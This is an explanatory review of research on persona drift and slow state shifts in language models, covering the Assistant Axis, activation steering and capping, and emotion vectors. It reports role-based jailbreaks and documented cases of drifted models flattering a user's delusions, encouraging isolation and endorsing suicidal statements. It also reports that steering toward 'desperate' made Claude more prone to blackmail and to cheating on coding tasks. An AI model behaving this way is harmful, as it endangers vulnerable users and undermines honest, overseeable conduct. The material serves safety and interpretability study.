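# Slow shifts in a language model's overall state, and what they do to its behavior over long interactions

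## What a slow state shift is, and how a language model could carry one

Over a long conversation or work session, a language model's manner, emotional tone, stated beliefs and habits can change in ways that no single message explains. A state shift is a change of this kind in a model's general dispositions, visible on questions unrelated to the latest message. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *ContextEcho*. They gave a model the record of a real programming session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and late in the session told it to set the coding task aside and name its favorite programming language. The model picked Python. When they replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and asked again, the same model said it had no preferences, which is also the usual answer in a fresh chat.

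The question was identical both times, but the context differed, which is all the text the model can read when it writes its next word, including its own earlier replies. It is less clear whether the change is slow, because Ding and colleagues often found it already in place at the earliest point they measured. They also measured only the replies and did not assume that a hidden "persona state" inside the model had moved. So it remains unclear how fast such shifts develop, how much of a model's behavior they affect, and whether anything besides the text carries them.

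### The comparison with neuromodulators

Some researchers liken these shifts to the effects of neuromodulators, brain chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond. Fast signals between neurons cross synapses, tight contacts between two cells, and involve only those two cells. According to *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024), a synaptic signal travels tens of nanometers with a delay of about one millisecond. Neuromodulators are instead usually released into the space between cells, where they diffuse to any receptors within reach.

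Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali (2025), in *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*, describe what this kind of signaling does. Their account yields four properties against which to test the comparison:

- Neuromodulators act slowly. Their effects set in late and last for seconds, minutes or longer.
- They act widely. They can diffuse over micrometers to millimeters and influence entire brain regions.
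- They carry little specific content. A change in serotonin level does not tell the receiving cell which sound the ear picked up.
- They change how the brain processes other signals. In one brainstem region that handles hearing, serotonin strengthens the input a neuron gets from several senses and weakens the input the same neuron gets from auditory fibers.

Neuroscientists often express the last property as gain, which is how much influence one population of neurons has over another. *It's about time*, an article on dynamical systems and brain imaging, describes a simulation in which raising the gain at intermediate levels of excitability made synchrony between regions jump abruptly. A sudden change in behavior can therefore come from a gradual change in an underlying variable.

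The biology does not always fit these four properties. Zhang and colleagues also report dopamine release in hotspots less than 5 micrometers across that last about a tenth of a second, and Özçete and colleagues note that ordinary synapses can share the delay and the low specificity. The comparison would therefore still have some value if a language model lacked one of the four.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply it most directly in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. Working mainly with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, they looked for internal signals of six conditions, including whether the prompt presents a task as a test and whether it describes errors as dangerous. They then altered those signals, which changed the models' answers. They compare the signals to serotonin and call the alteration "a form of artificial neuromodulation". Classifiers trained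 on math and general-knowledge questions also recognized the conditions on a different set of factual questions, with an average accuracy of 81% in the Qwen models, where guessing would score 50%. This is some support for wide reach and low specific content. But each experiment used a single prompt with a framing sentence in front, so none of them tested slowness.

Other groups have designed systems around this idea. *A Hormone-inspired Emotion Layer for Transformer language models (HELT)* (2026) adds a component that computes six continuous "hormone" values and uses them to adjust a model's internal representations. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) uses one learned "care" signal to influence which reply a supportive chatbot gives. These modulators were built in, so neither system is evidence that an ordinary model develops one on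 its own.

### How a transformer holds a conversation

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A 300-word reply takes at least 300 runs.

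Within a run, the network first converts each word into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each vector. The numbers at a given layer and word position are the model's activations. Information moves from one position to another through attention, which works as follows. At every position the layer multiplies the activations by three fixed matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process the current word, it compares that word's query *q* with the key *k* of every word so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

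weight on word *j* = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ the sum of exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) over all words *i* so far

Here *d* is the number of entries in the key vector. The current position then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer contains many attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different matrices. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next word.

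The matrices are part of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which do not change during a conversation. Only the context and the stored computations on it carry over from one word to the next. The key-value cache stores the keys and values for earlier positions so that the software need not compute them again. Each position draws only on itself and the positions before it, so later text never changes an existing entry. In ordinary use, the context determines everything in the cache, so deleting the cache and running the same text through the model again would produce the same entries, apart from rounding.

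In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) use this design as the basis for an objection that bears on the fourth property. In a person, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the episode lasts. Each run of a transformer, they write, is "computationally fixed in its structure", with no sustained shift in how the network weights incoming information. The matrices are indeed fixed, but the attention weights depend on the activations, which depend on everything earlier in the context. The same sentence can therefore get a large weight after one history and a small weight after another. Experiments can settle whether a long history alters that weighting broadly and durably, and Goldenberg and Gross say that evidence of sustained reorganization would change their minds.

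### Reading and changing activations

Much of the evidence on state shifts comes from work with directions, which are lines in the space of activations along which one trait or concept varies. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction for factuality by giving a model yes/no questions, each followed once by the true answer and once by the false one. They recorded the activations at the answer word and fitted a probe, here a simple statistical classifier called a logistic regression, to tell true answers from false ones. The probe's coefficients give the direction.

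The projection of an activation onto a direction is how far the activation lies along that direction. For example, if vectors had only two numbers, the projection of the activation (3, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Real models use thousands of numbers per vector, but the arithmetic is the same.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether behavior changes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives the general formula, which replaces the activation *v* with *v* + *m* · *d*, where *d* is now the direction and *m* sets the strength. In the toy example, steering with *m* = 2 moves the activation to (4.2, 2.6) and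 raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6.

When Li, Bai and colleagues steered one Qwen3 model along a direction for computational effort, its answers became 28% shorter, while its accuracy on math problems rose from 81% to 88%. Using probes, they could also distinguish almost perfectly, in the larger Qwen3 models, between prompts asking for an explanation suited to a researcher and those asking for one suited to a small child. Yet steering along this audience direction alone barely changed the answers, and they concluded that the models encode the audience without using it. That conclusion may be too strong, because when they steered all six directions at once in the largest model, the audience score moved more than any other, though they tested this on only 16 questions.

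### How context could shift a model's dispositions

A model's weights are fixed during an ordinary conversation, so any change must come through the context. One possible route is dilution, in which early instructions receive a smaller share of attention as the context grows. If attention were spread evenly across all words, a 500-word instruction would get 50% of it in a 1,000-word context and 1% in a 50,000-word context.

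Real attention weights vary with how well each key matches the current query. If every word of the instruction matches well enough to add 3 to its exponent, each of those words gets about 20 times the weight of any other word, and the instruction's share of attention in the 50,000-word context is about 17% instead of 1%. The share still falls as the context grows (it would have been 95% at 1,000 words), but how far it falls depends on the content of the text and what the model is writing at that moment.

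The early evidence on this comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), who tested LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both now superseded, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, which is an instruction given before the conversation, such as "always reply in French". To check a chatbot at a given turn (one message to it, plus its reply), they replaced the incoming message with a test question and had a short program score the answer, for example for the probability that it was French. On average over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less closely within eight turns. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never been shown and could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

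The same researchers then measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, and plotted the share that one attention head gave to the system prompt across 12 conversations. The share stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Uniform attention would have produced a smooth decline with every added word, whoever wrote it. Li, Liu and colleagues say they showed only that attention and adherence decline together. They then raised the prompt's share artificially by replacing a share π with π to the power *k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. Adherence improved, but the model lost some accuracy on a general knowledge test. This makes it likely that attention to an instruction affects how well a model follows it. It is weaker evidence that falling attention caused the original drift, since extra weight on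 the prompt might help whatever the cause.

Newer models still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD for 28 messages, 14 from each side, and the portrayal faded as the conversations went on. Reinserting the full character description at intervals reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, while adding a few sentences that named the behaviors that had slipped reduced it by 87%. If dilution alone caused the drift, we would expect the full description to work at least as well as a short correction. But the correction also included new information about where the model had gone wrong, so the comparison isn't a clean test of dilution.

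Dilution also may not explain a change in a model's default assistant manner, because that manner comes largely from training and there may be no early instruction to dilute. In the Python example, filler of equal length left the manner intact, which suggests that length alone did not cause the change.

Another route is carryover, where a behavior in one turn tends to recur in the next because it is in the context. Transformers pick up patterns from examples in their context without changes to their weights, and a model's own replies are examples too. If one reply opens with praise for the user, the next is somewhat more likely to do the same, and each repetition adds to the pattern. A few examples are enough to have an effect. Lampinen and colleagues told a model that it was "opposite day" and then showed it two questions with reversed answers. On new questions, a factuality direction they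 had fitted in an empty context then scored false answers higher than true ones.

The model may also infer what kind of character is speaking. Training on human writing rewards a model for inferring who wrote a text, since a frustrated customer and a satisfied one continue their sentences differently. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant as a character that the model writes, much as a novelist would. Later training makes that character the default, and researchers have found a direction, the Assistant Axis, that separates it from the other characters a model can play. A long conversation can give the model evidence that it is playing one of those other characters. Lampinen and colleagues consider this consistent with their finding that a science fiction story clearly presented as a story shifted the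 model's representations much less than a conversation in which the model itself appeared to take part.

These routes can operate together, but they should affect behavior differently. Dilution weakens the effect of instructions given early in the text. Carryover should mainly bring back behaviors that have already appeared. A change of inferred character should alter many behaviors at once, including ones that had not come up before, which makes it the closest of the three to the action of a neuromodulator.

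### Three rival explanations

When a model answers an unrelated question differently late in a session, the wording of the latest message may have caused the change, with no effect from the history. Researchers can test this by asking the identical question after different histories. Ding and colleagues did this, so the latest message alone cannot account for the choice of Python.

Alternatively, the accumulated text causes the change. If so, a fresh copy of the model that reads the transcript should show the same shift, and editing or removing the relevant parts should undo it. Lampinen and colleagues ran a version of this test on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They gave it conversations it had not produced, and its internal representations changed in much the same way as when it held a similar conversation itself.

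A persistent internal state could also cause the change. In the strong form of this explanation, the model carries information that the text does not determine. An ordinary transformer has nowhere to keep such information, because its cache can be rebuilt from the text alone. Steering creates an exception. If an experimenter steers a model through the first part of a conversation and then stops, the altered keys and values stay in the cache. If the behavior persists too, the experimenter can test whether the cache or the text sustains it by clearing the cache and rerunning the same text without steering. The behavior will disappear if it depended on the altered cache and remain if the text is enough to produce it.

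A weaker form of the claim allows the accumulated text to be the original cause. The model computes some internal variable from the text, recomputing it as it writes, and that variable affects many behaviors at once. Sofroniew and colleagues, who found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw no evidence of an emotional state held in persistent neural activity, but they note that the model could track one by attending to earlier positions. To support the weaker form, researchers would need to find a direction whose projection changes over a conversation and predicts behavior on unrelated questions. They would also need to show that steering along that direction, with the text held constant, changes the behavior.

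## Therapy and philosophy conversations that move a model away from its assistant character

The Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, comes close to meeting these requirements. Three open models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in simulated conversations about coding or writing. They moved away from that end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, a movement Lu and colleagues call persona drift. When the researchers pushed the activations along the axis, the models' behavior also changed. It is less clear whether the drift is slow, because the message a model had just received predicted its position fairly well.

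### How the researchers built the axis

The method builds on persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a single character trait. To find one, a researcher instructs a model to show the trait in some responses and suppress it in others, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model might count as a mind, Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, and showed that the vectors predict how a model's character changes after further training on narrow material.

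Lu and colleagues applied the idea to whole characters. They used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, and five system prompts for each role.
2. They put the same 240 questions to every role under each of its five prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"
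3. Another language model judged whether each response was fully in character, partly in character (still calling itself an AI, for example) or not in character at all. The researchers discarded the last group.
4. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the words of the remaining responses, which gave one vector for a role. Full and partial role-play counted separately, so some roles had two.
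5. They put the same questions to the model with no role, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged those activations too.

This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Accounting for 70% of the variation among roles took 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

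The first component was similar in all three models, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. On a scale where the two most extreme roles mark 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of this component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. So the characters these models can play differ most in how much they resemble the assistant.

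Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis by a simple subtraction, which they carried out at every layer:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

A high projection on the axis means the activations resemble those of the default assistant. The axis and the first component point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Lu and colleagues still recommend the subtraction to anyone repeating the work, since the first component may mean something else in another model. Its meaning may also change with the list of roles. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used roles ranging from small to large social scale, and in two models with about 8 billion parameters the main variation followed that scale. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis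 was only 0.23 in one model and 0.35 in the other.

The subtraction itself seems fairly robust. Yoo, Rozen and Harris rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the similarity between two runs of their own procedure.

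At least part of the axis exists before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues also examined base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had that training. When they ran the Gemma role-play responses through the base version of Gemma, each role's vector was almost identical to the one from the assistant-trained version. They also steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama toward the assistant end of the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering made the completions describe therapists, consultants and other helpful people more often, and a spiritual or religious purpose less often. The assistant character seems to draw on human characters the model had already learned from its training text.

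### What steering along the axis changes

To test whether the models use this direction, the researchers steered them along it. They gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" The models normally adopt these roles while still calling themselves an AI. Without steering, Qwen in the role of an economist answered that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma invented nonhuman ones more often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever the question was.

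Lu and colleagues also tested whether steering protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Their 1,100 jailbreaks assigned the model a role likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, while the same requests without the role got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering toward the assistant end reduced the jailbreaks' success rate significantly. The steered models rarely refused outright, and in most cases they engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. When Yoo and colleagues tested a different jailbreak in nine languages, steering cut Qwen's rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%.

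A change along this one direction therefore affects a model's stated identity, invented biography, prose style and willingness to help with harmful requests. These effects are broad enough to fit the comparison with neuromodulators. However, a model's beliefs can apparently shift along with its position on the axis without depending on it. *Social Priors* (2026) describes versions of Qwen 3 32B whose further training had given them different beliefs about the world they operate in. All of them had also moved away from the assistant end of the axis, but holding their activations near that end did not change how strongly each version endorsed the claims of its own world.

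### The drift conversations

Lu and colleagues studied how the models move during a conversation by having other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user. They wrote five user profiles for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. One profile was a graduate student struggling with perfectionism who turns to a chatbot late at night, and another was a media artist who treats the conversation as collaborative world-building. Each profile had 20 topics, for a total of 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The researchers averaged the activations over each reply, then over all the conversations at the same turn, and projected the result onto the axis.

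The models drifted slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They ended up much further away in therapy and philosophy. This held for all three models and all three simulated users. However, Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted more in philosophy than in therapy. The coding result may not extend to longer work, since Ding and colleagues found persona drift in long programming sessions.

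The target models had no system prompt in these conversations, which largely rules out dilution as an explanation.

A falling average doesn't reliably show how quickly individual conversations move away from the assistant character. When Lu and colleagues repeated the measurement with the first principal component, therapy and philosophy conversations often moved further from the assistant as they went on, but some started out lower because the opening message had already caused part of the shift. Also, if 100 conversations each dropped abruptly but at different turns, their average would still decline gradually.

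The researchers next grouped the user messages by meaning and looked at which groups came before the lowest projections. Four kinds stood out:

- Messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, for instance by complaining that it was "still hedging".
- Demands that it describe its experiences, such as what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out".
- Requests for writing in a specific voice, for example one that was rougher and more ironic.
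- Emotional disclosures, as when a user described their hands shaking badly in a pottery class.

Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing requests and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end. The pottery message is the most interesting example because the user doesn't ask the model to be anyone else. It fits the idea that a model infers from the conversation what kind of character is speaking. In the text a model learned from, a confession like this would more often get a reply from a friend than from a technical consultant.

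### How well the latest message predicts a model's position

If a model's position on the axis were a slow state, it should depend on more than the latest message. Lu and colleagues tested this with about 15,000 user messages per model. They converted each message into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and used a regression on the embeddings to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), depending on the model, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

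The latest message predicted the model's position well but predicted changes in that position badly. A slow state would tend to produce the opposite pattern. Room temperature, for example, changes slowly. If we know whether the heating is on, we can tell whether the room is getting warmer, but not how warm it is, because that depends on the past few hours. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the most recent message and not on where the model was before.

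The low figure for change may look puzzling if the latest message matters so much. But the change also depends on the previous position, and the latest message carries only indirect information about that. Suppose a model has no memory at all, so that each position comes from the latest message plus random noise that is independent from turn to turn. If the effects of successive messages have a correlation of ρ, the latest message should account for the following share of the variation in change:

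(1 − ρ)² · R² ÷ 2(1 − ρ · R²)

If the R² for position is 0.65, the middle of the reported range, the share would be 0.33 when successive messages are unrelated (ρ = 0) and would fall to 0.10, the value Lu and colleagues observed, when ρ is 0.56. A correlation of that size is plausible because messages in the same conversation usually resemble one another. The two results are therefore roughly what we would expect from a model whose position follows the user's messages, with no slow variable involved.

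These results do not rule out an influence from earlier turns, because the user's messages also depend on those turns, as Lu and colleagues note. For example, a model's early replies might be unusually intimate, and the user might respond by confiding more. By the tenth turn, the user's message would reflect everything that led up to it. An embedding of that message would predict the model's position well even if the model had moved there gradually over ten turns and the latest message had contributed almost nothing.

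The mix of domains raises a similar problem. An embedding easily distinguishes a question about code from a discussion of machine consciousness, and the models' average positions differed between those domains. Some of the 53% to 77% of variation in position that the embeddings explained therefore probably reflects the conversation's overall topic, which the first message would have revealed as well as the last. The remaining 23% to 47% could come partly from history and partly from detail that the researchers' small embedding model misses. A cleaner test would send the same message after different histories and compare the projections.

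### Where earlier turns could have an effect

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments that suggest how earlier turns might matter. Both used Qwen 3 32B and the kind of conversation in which Lu and colleagues had gradually led it to describe itself as conscious. In one experiment, they held the activations near the assistant end only while the model wrote its replies. The projections stayed close to the assistant end during the replies, as intended, but during the user's messages they were nearly the same as in a run without this intervention. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while it processes the user's text, and that its own character is active only while it writes.

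On this account, the model does not hold one position continuously, so something must restore the character at the start of each reply. To find out what, Beckmann and Butlin left the text unchanged but shifted the key-value cache entries for the model's own past replies by about 15% along the axis. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a language model every time with the edited one. A judge also scored answers to 12 further questions about experience, morality and safety on a scale from 0 to 9 for how far they had moved from the assistant. The average fell from 5.5 to 2.1 with the edit.

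The text was the same in both conditions, so the stored activations must have made the difference. This suggests that a model partly rebuilds its current character from its own earlier replies, an influence that a regression on the user's latest message would capture only indirectly. It is not evidence of a hidden state independent of the text, because in an ordinary conversation the text determines the stored activations. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary, and because the edit was artificial, it shows that past activations can change a reply but not how much they contribute to ordinary drift. We still think it is better evidence for an effect of conversation history than anything in the drift conversations.

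### Whether drift leads to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position in one turn predicts how it behaves in the next. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 first turns. They followed each one with 440 harmful questions, each in a separate conversation, including a request for ransomware attack strategies. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer in the second turn. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the first reply's position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the second was harmful.

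The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave many more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave any. Distance from the assistant therefore seems to make harmful behavior possible without determining whether it occurs. Similarly, a neuromodulator carries little specific information, and its effect depends on what else the circuit is doing.

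The harmful questions were unrelated to the harmless ones before them, so the experiment meets part of the requirement that a projection should predict behavior on unrelated questions. But the instruction to play a role was still in the context when the model received the harmful question, and it could have both lowered the projection and, independently, caused the harmful answer. The correlation alone can't rule this out, so the evidence for a causal role comes from the steering results and from what happened when the researchers kept the projection from falling.

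### Activation capping

Constant steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that were fine to begin with, and this can damage a model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection falls below a threshold. The rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

where *h* is the activation, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, *h* · *v* is the projection and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 2, then *h* · *v* − τ is −3, which is less than 0, so the rule subtracts −3 times *v*. That is the same as adding 3 times *v*, and it raises the projection to exactly 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes.

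The name is slightly confusing because the rule sets a minimum, not a maximum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which uses the method to change a model's reasoning, treats setting a minimum and setting a maximum as separate operations and calls the first a floor.

To choose the threshold, the researchers collected projections from 912,000 responses, including default answers and responses in many roles and with many character traits. They chose the 25th percentile, the value below which a quarter of the projections fall, because it gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped several at once, using layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

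With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the role-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its own summary. Performance held up on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few settings improved some scores slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the final settings partly for their results on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new tests. The jailbreaks also assign the model a role outright, so they test resistance to attack rather than gradual drift.

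The 25th percentile lies close to the default assistant's average projection, which suggests that capping slightly adjusts many ordinary replies, even in English. It would do more in other languages. Yoo and colleagues measured Qwen's default state in 30 other languages, and in every one it fell below the threshold that Lu and colleagues had set using English, so the cap would trigger even if the model had not drifted. The axis itself also varied between languages. Its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. The Swahili measurements were noisier, but the axes from two independent runs were far more similar to each other (0.89) than to the English axis. A single English axis is therefore an incomplete measure of how assistant-like a multilingual model is.

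### Conversations that went wrong

Lu and colleagues examined several conversations in detail, with a person or a language model playing the user. In one, a user talked with Qwen about AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept objecting that there was more to it than pattern matching. The projection fell as the conversation went on. When the user mentioned that family members were worried, Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality", and it later called the user a pioneer. In another, a user confided a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever, did not encourage contact with anyone else, and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

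The most serious case involved Llama. A simulated user in distress grew attached to the model. Llama responded cautiously at first, then claimed a special relationship with the user. The projection declined slowly. Near the end, the user spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea and did not treat it as an emergency.

The researchers replayed these conversations with the same user messages and activation capping switched on. Qwen responded to the claims about consciousness with suitable caution and suggested that the isolated user connect with other people. Llama recognized the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. Because the user messages were identical, the change in the replies must come from the intervention. This is the most direct evidence that position on the axis contributes to the harm in drifted conversations. It doesn't show that an early decline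 in the projection causes later harm, because capping was active throughout. Testing that would require capping only the first few turns and checking whether later replies were still harmful. The replays also could not show how a user would have reacted to better replies.

Another conversation shows that the movement can reverse. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and its projection dropped immediately. Questions about the character's background lowered the projection further, while requests for ordinary explanations raised it, eventually back to the assistant's usual range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. The instruction to play the broker was still in the context, but a few ordinary requests had evidently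 undone most of its effect. A slow chemical state in the brain can also wear off, but this state appears to depend mainly on what the conversation is currently about.

### Simulated users and newer models

Language models played the users in these conversations, so the drift results depend on how well such models imitate people. Lu and colleagues had people inspect all the transcripts, and they name the lack of a human study as a limitation. They also told the user model that its purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in its conversation partner. This instruction applied in all four domains, so it does not by itself explain why therapy and philosophy differed from coding. But a discussion of machine consciousness gives a user looking for strange behavior many more openings than a statistics assignment does. Drift was probably greater in these conversations than in typical ones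 on the same subject.

Models that play users may also keep some habits of an assistant, such as deferring to others or explaining too much. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) studies this bias by comparing a direction for the user role with directions for 20 assistant-like traits. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such habits by telling their simulated users to be brief, to skip pleasantries and not to act like an assistant. Real users in distress may write longer, less focused messages, and it is hard to guess whether that would increase or reduce drift.

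*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether live readings of a model's activations help people understand the model. In the study, 246 people chatted with Llama 3.1 8B, and some saw a display of six traits, including empathy and sycophancy, that updated every turn. Those who saw the display judged the chatbot's behavior more accurately than those who did not. The study did not compare conversation topics or use the Assistant Axis, so it does not show whether real therapy-like conversations cause the same drift.

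The three models that Lu and colleagues tested are also well behind the most advanced current models. Only Qwen had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers turned its thinking mode off. All three are dense models, which use every weight to process each word, while many newer models use only part of the network at a time. Yoo and colleagues confirmed the axis and the effect of steering, but they used the same Qwen model and did not test long conversations.

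*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the closest thing to a replication on a newer model. Danilov and colleagues studied Gemma 3 4B, a small model one generation newer than the Gemma that Lu and colleagues used, and checked their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of them interpretable, and identified features that distinguish the detached assistant from a model immersed in a role or a story. These features sometimes became active when a user expressed strong emotion to the assistant with no role assigned, and the model's replies then turned bizarre and theatrical. Danilov and colleagues regard this as a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis.

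In the same kind of emotional conversation, Llama moved into the immersed mode over several turns, while Gemma entered it immediately. This kind of drift is therefore probably not always gradual. Two small models are not enough to establish which pattern is more common, or whether a frontier model would show either.

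## Emotional tone inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and what steering it does

Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for 171 emotion concepts, such as "calm" and "desperate", in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier model. Steering along these directions changes the model's behavior considerably. In tests, steering toward "desperate" made it much more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a programming task. But the directions mostly track the emotion that matters in the current passage rather than a slowly changing mood. Clearer evidence of emotional tone building up over many turns comes from Google's Gemma 3, whose replies become more distressed as a user keeps rejecting its answers.

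### How the researchers found the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a particular emotion. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, thoughts and dialogue. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories.

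They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. For each story they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, because by then the emotion should be clear. As with the Assistant Axis, they then subtracted one average from another:

vector for "desperate" = mean activation over the "desperate" stories − mean activation over the stories for all emotions

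The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. Some influences unrelated to emotion remained, so the researchers also ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model. They found the directions that accounted for half the variation in the resulting activations and removed them from every emotion vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

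### What the vectors respond to

If the vectors represent emotions rather than particular words, they should respond when a message's meaning changes but its wording barely does. The researchers tested this by changing a single number in a message. In one test, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose increased from safe to life-threatening, the projection onto the "afraid" vector, measured just before the model's reply, rose and the projection onto "calm" fell.

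A principal component analysis of the 171 emotion vectors showed that they differ most in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and roughly followed arousal, or intensity, with serene emotions at one end and angry or playful ones at the other. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the valence ratings correlated with the first component at 0.81, and the arousal ratings correlated with the second at 0.66.

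Other models have a similar structure. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same two dimensions in three open models. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Valence was clear, with a 0.72 correlation to human ratings. Arousal reached 0.67, but only in the later layers and only with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. The vectors therefore seem to come largely from the text used in a model's initial training. Sofroniew and colleagues report that Claude's later training changed how strongly the vectors activate, for example raising "broody" and "reflective" and lowering "enthusiastic".

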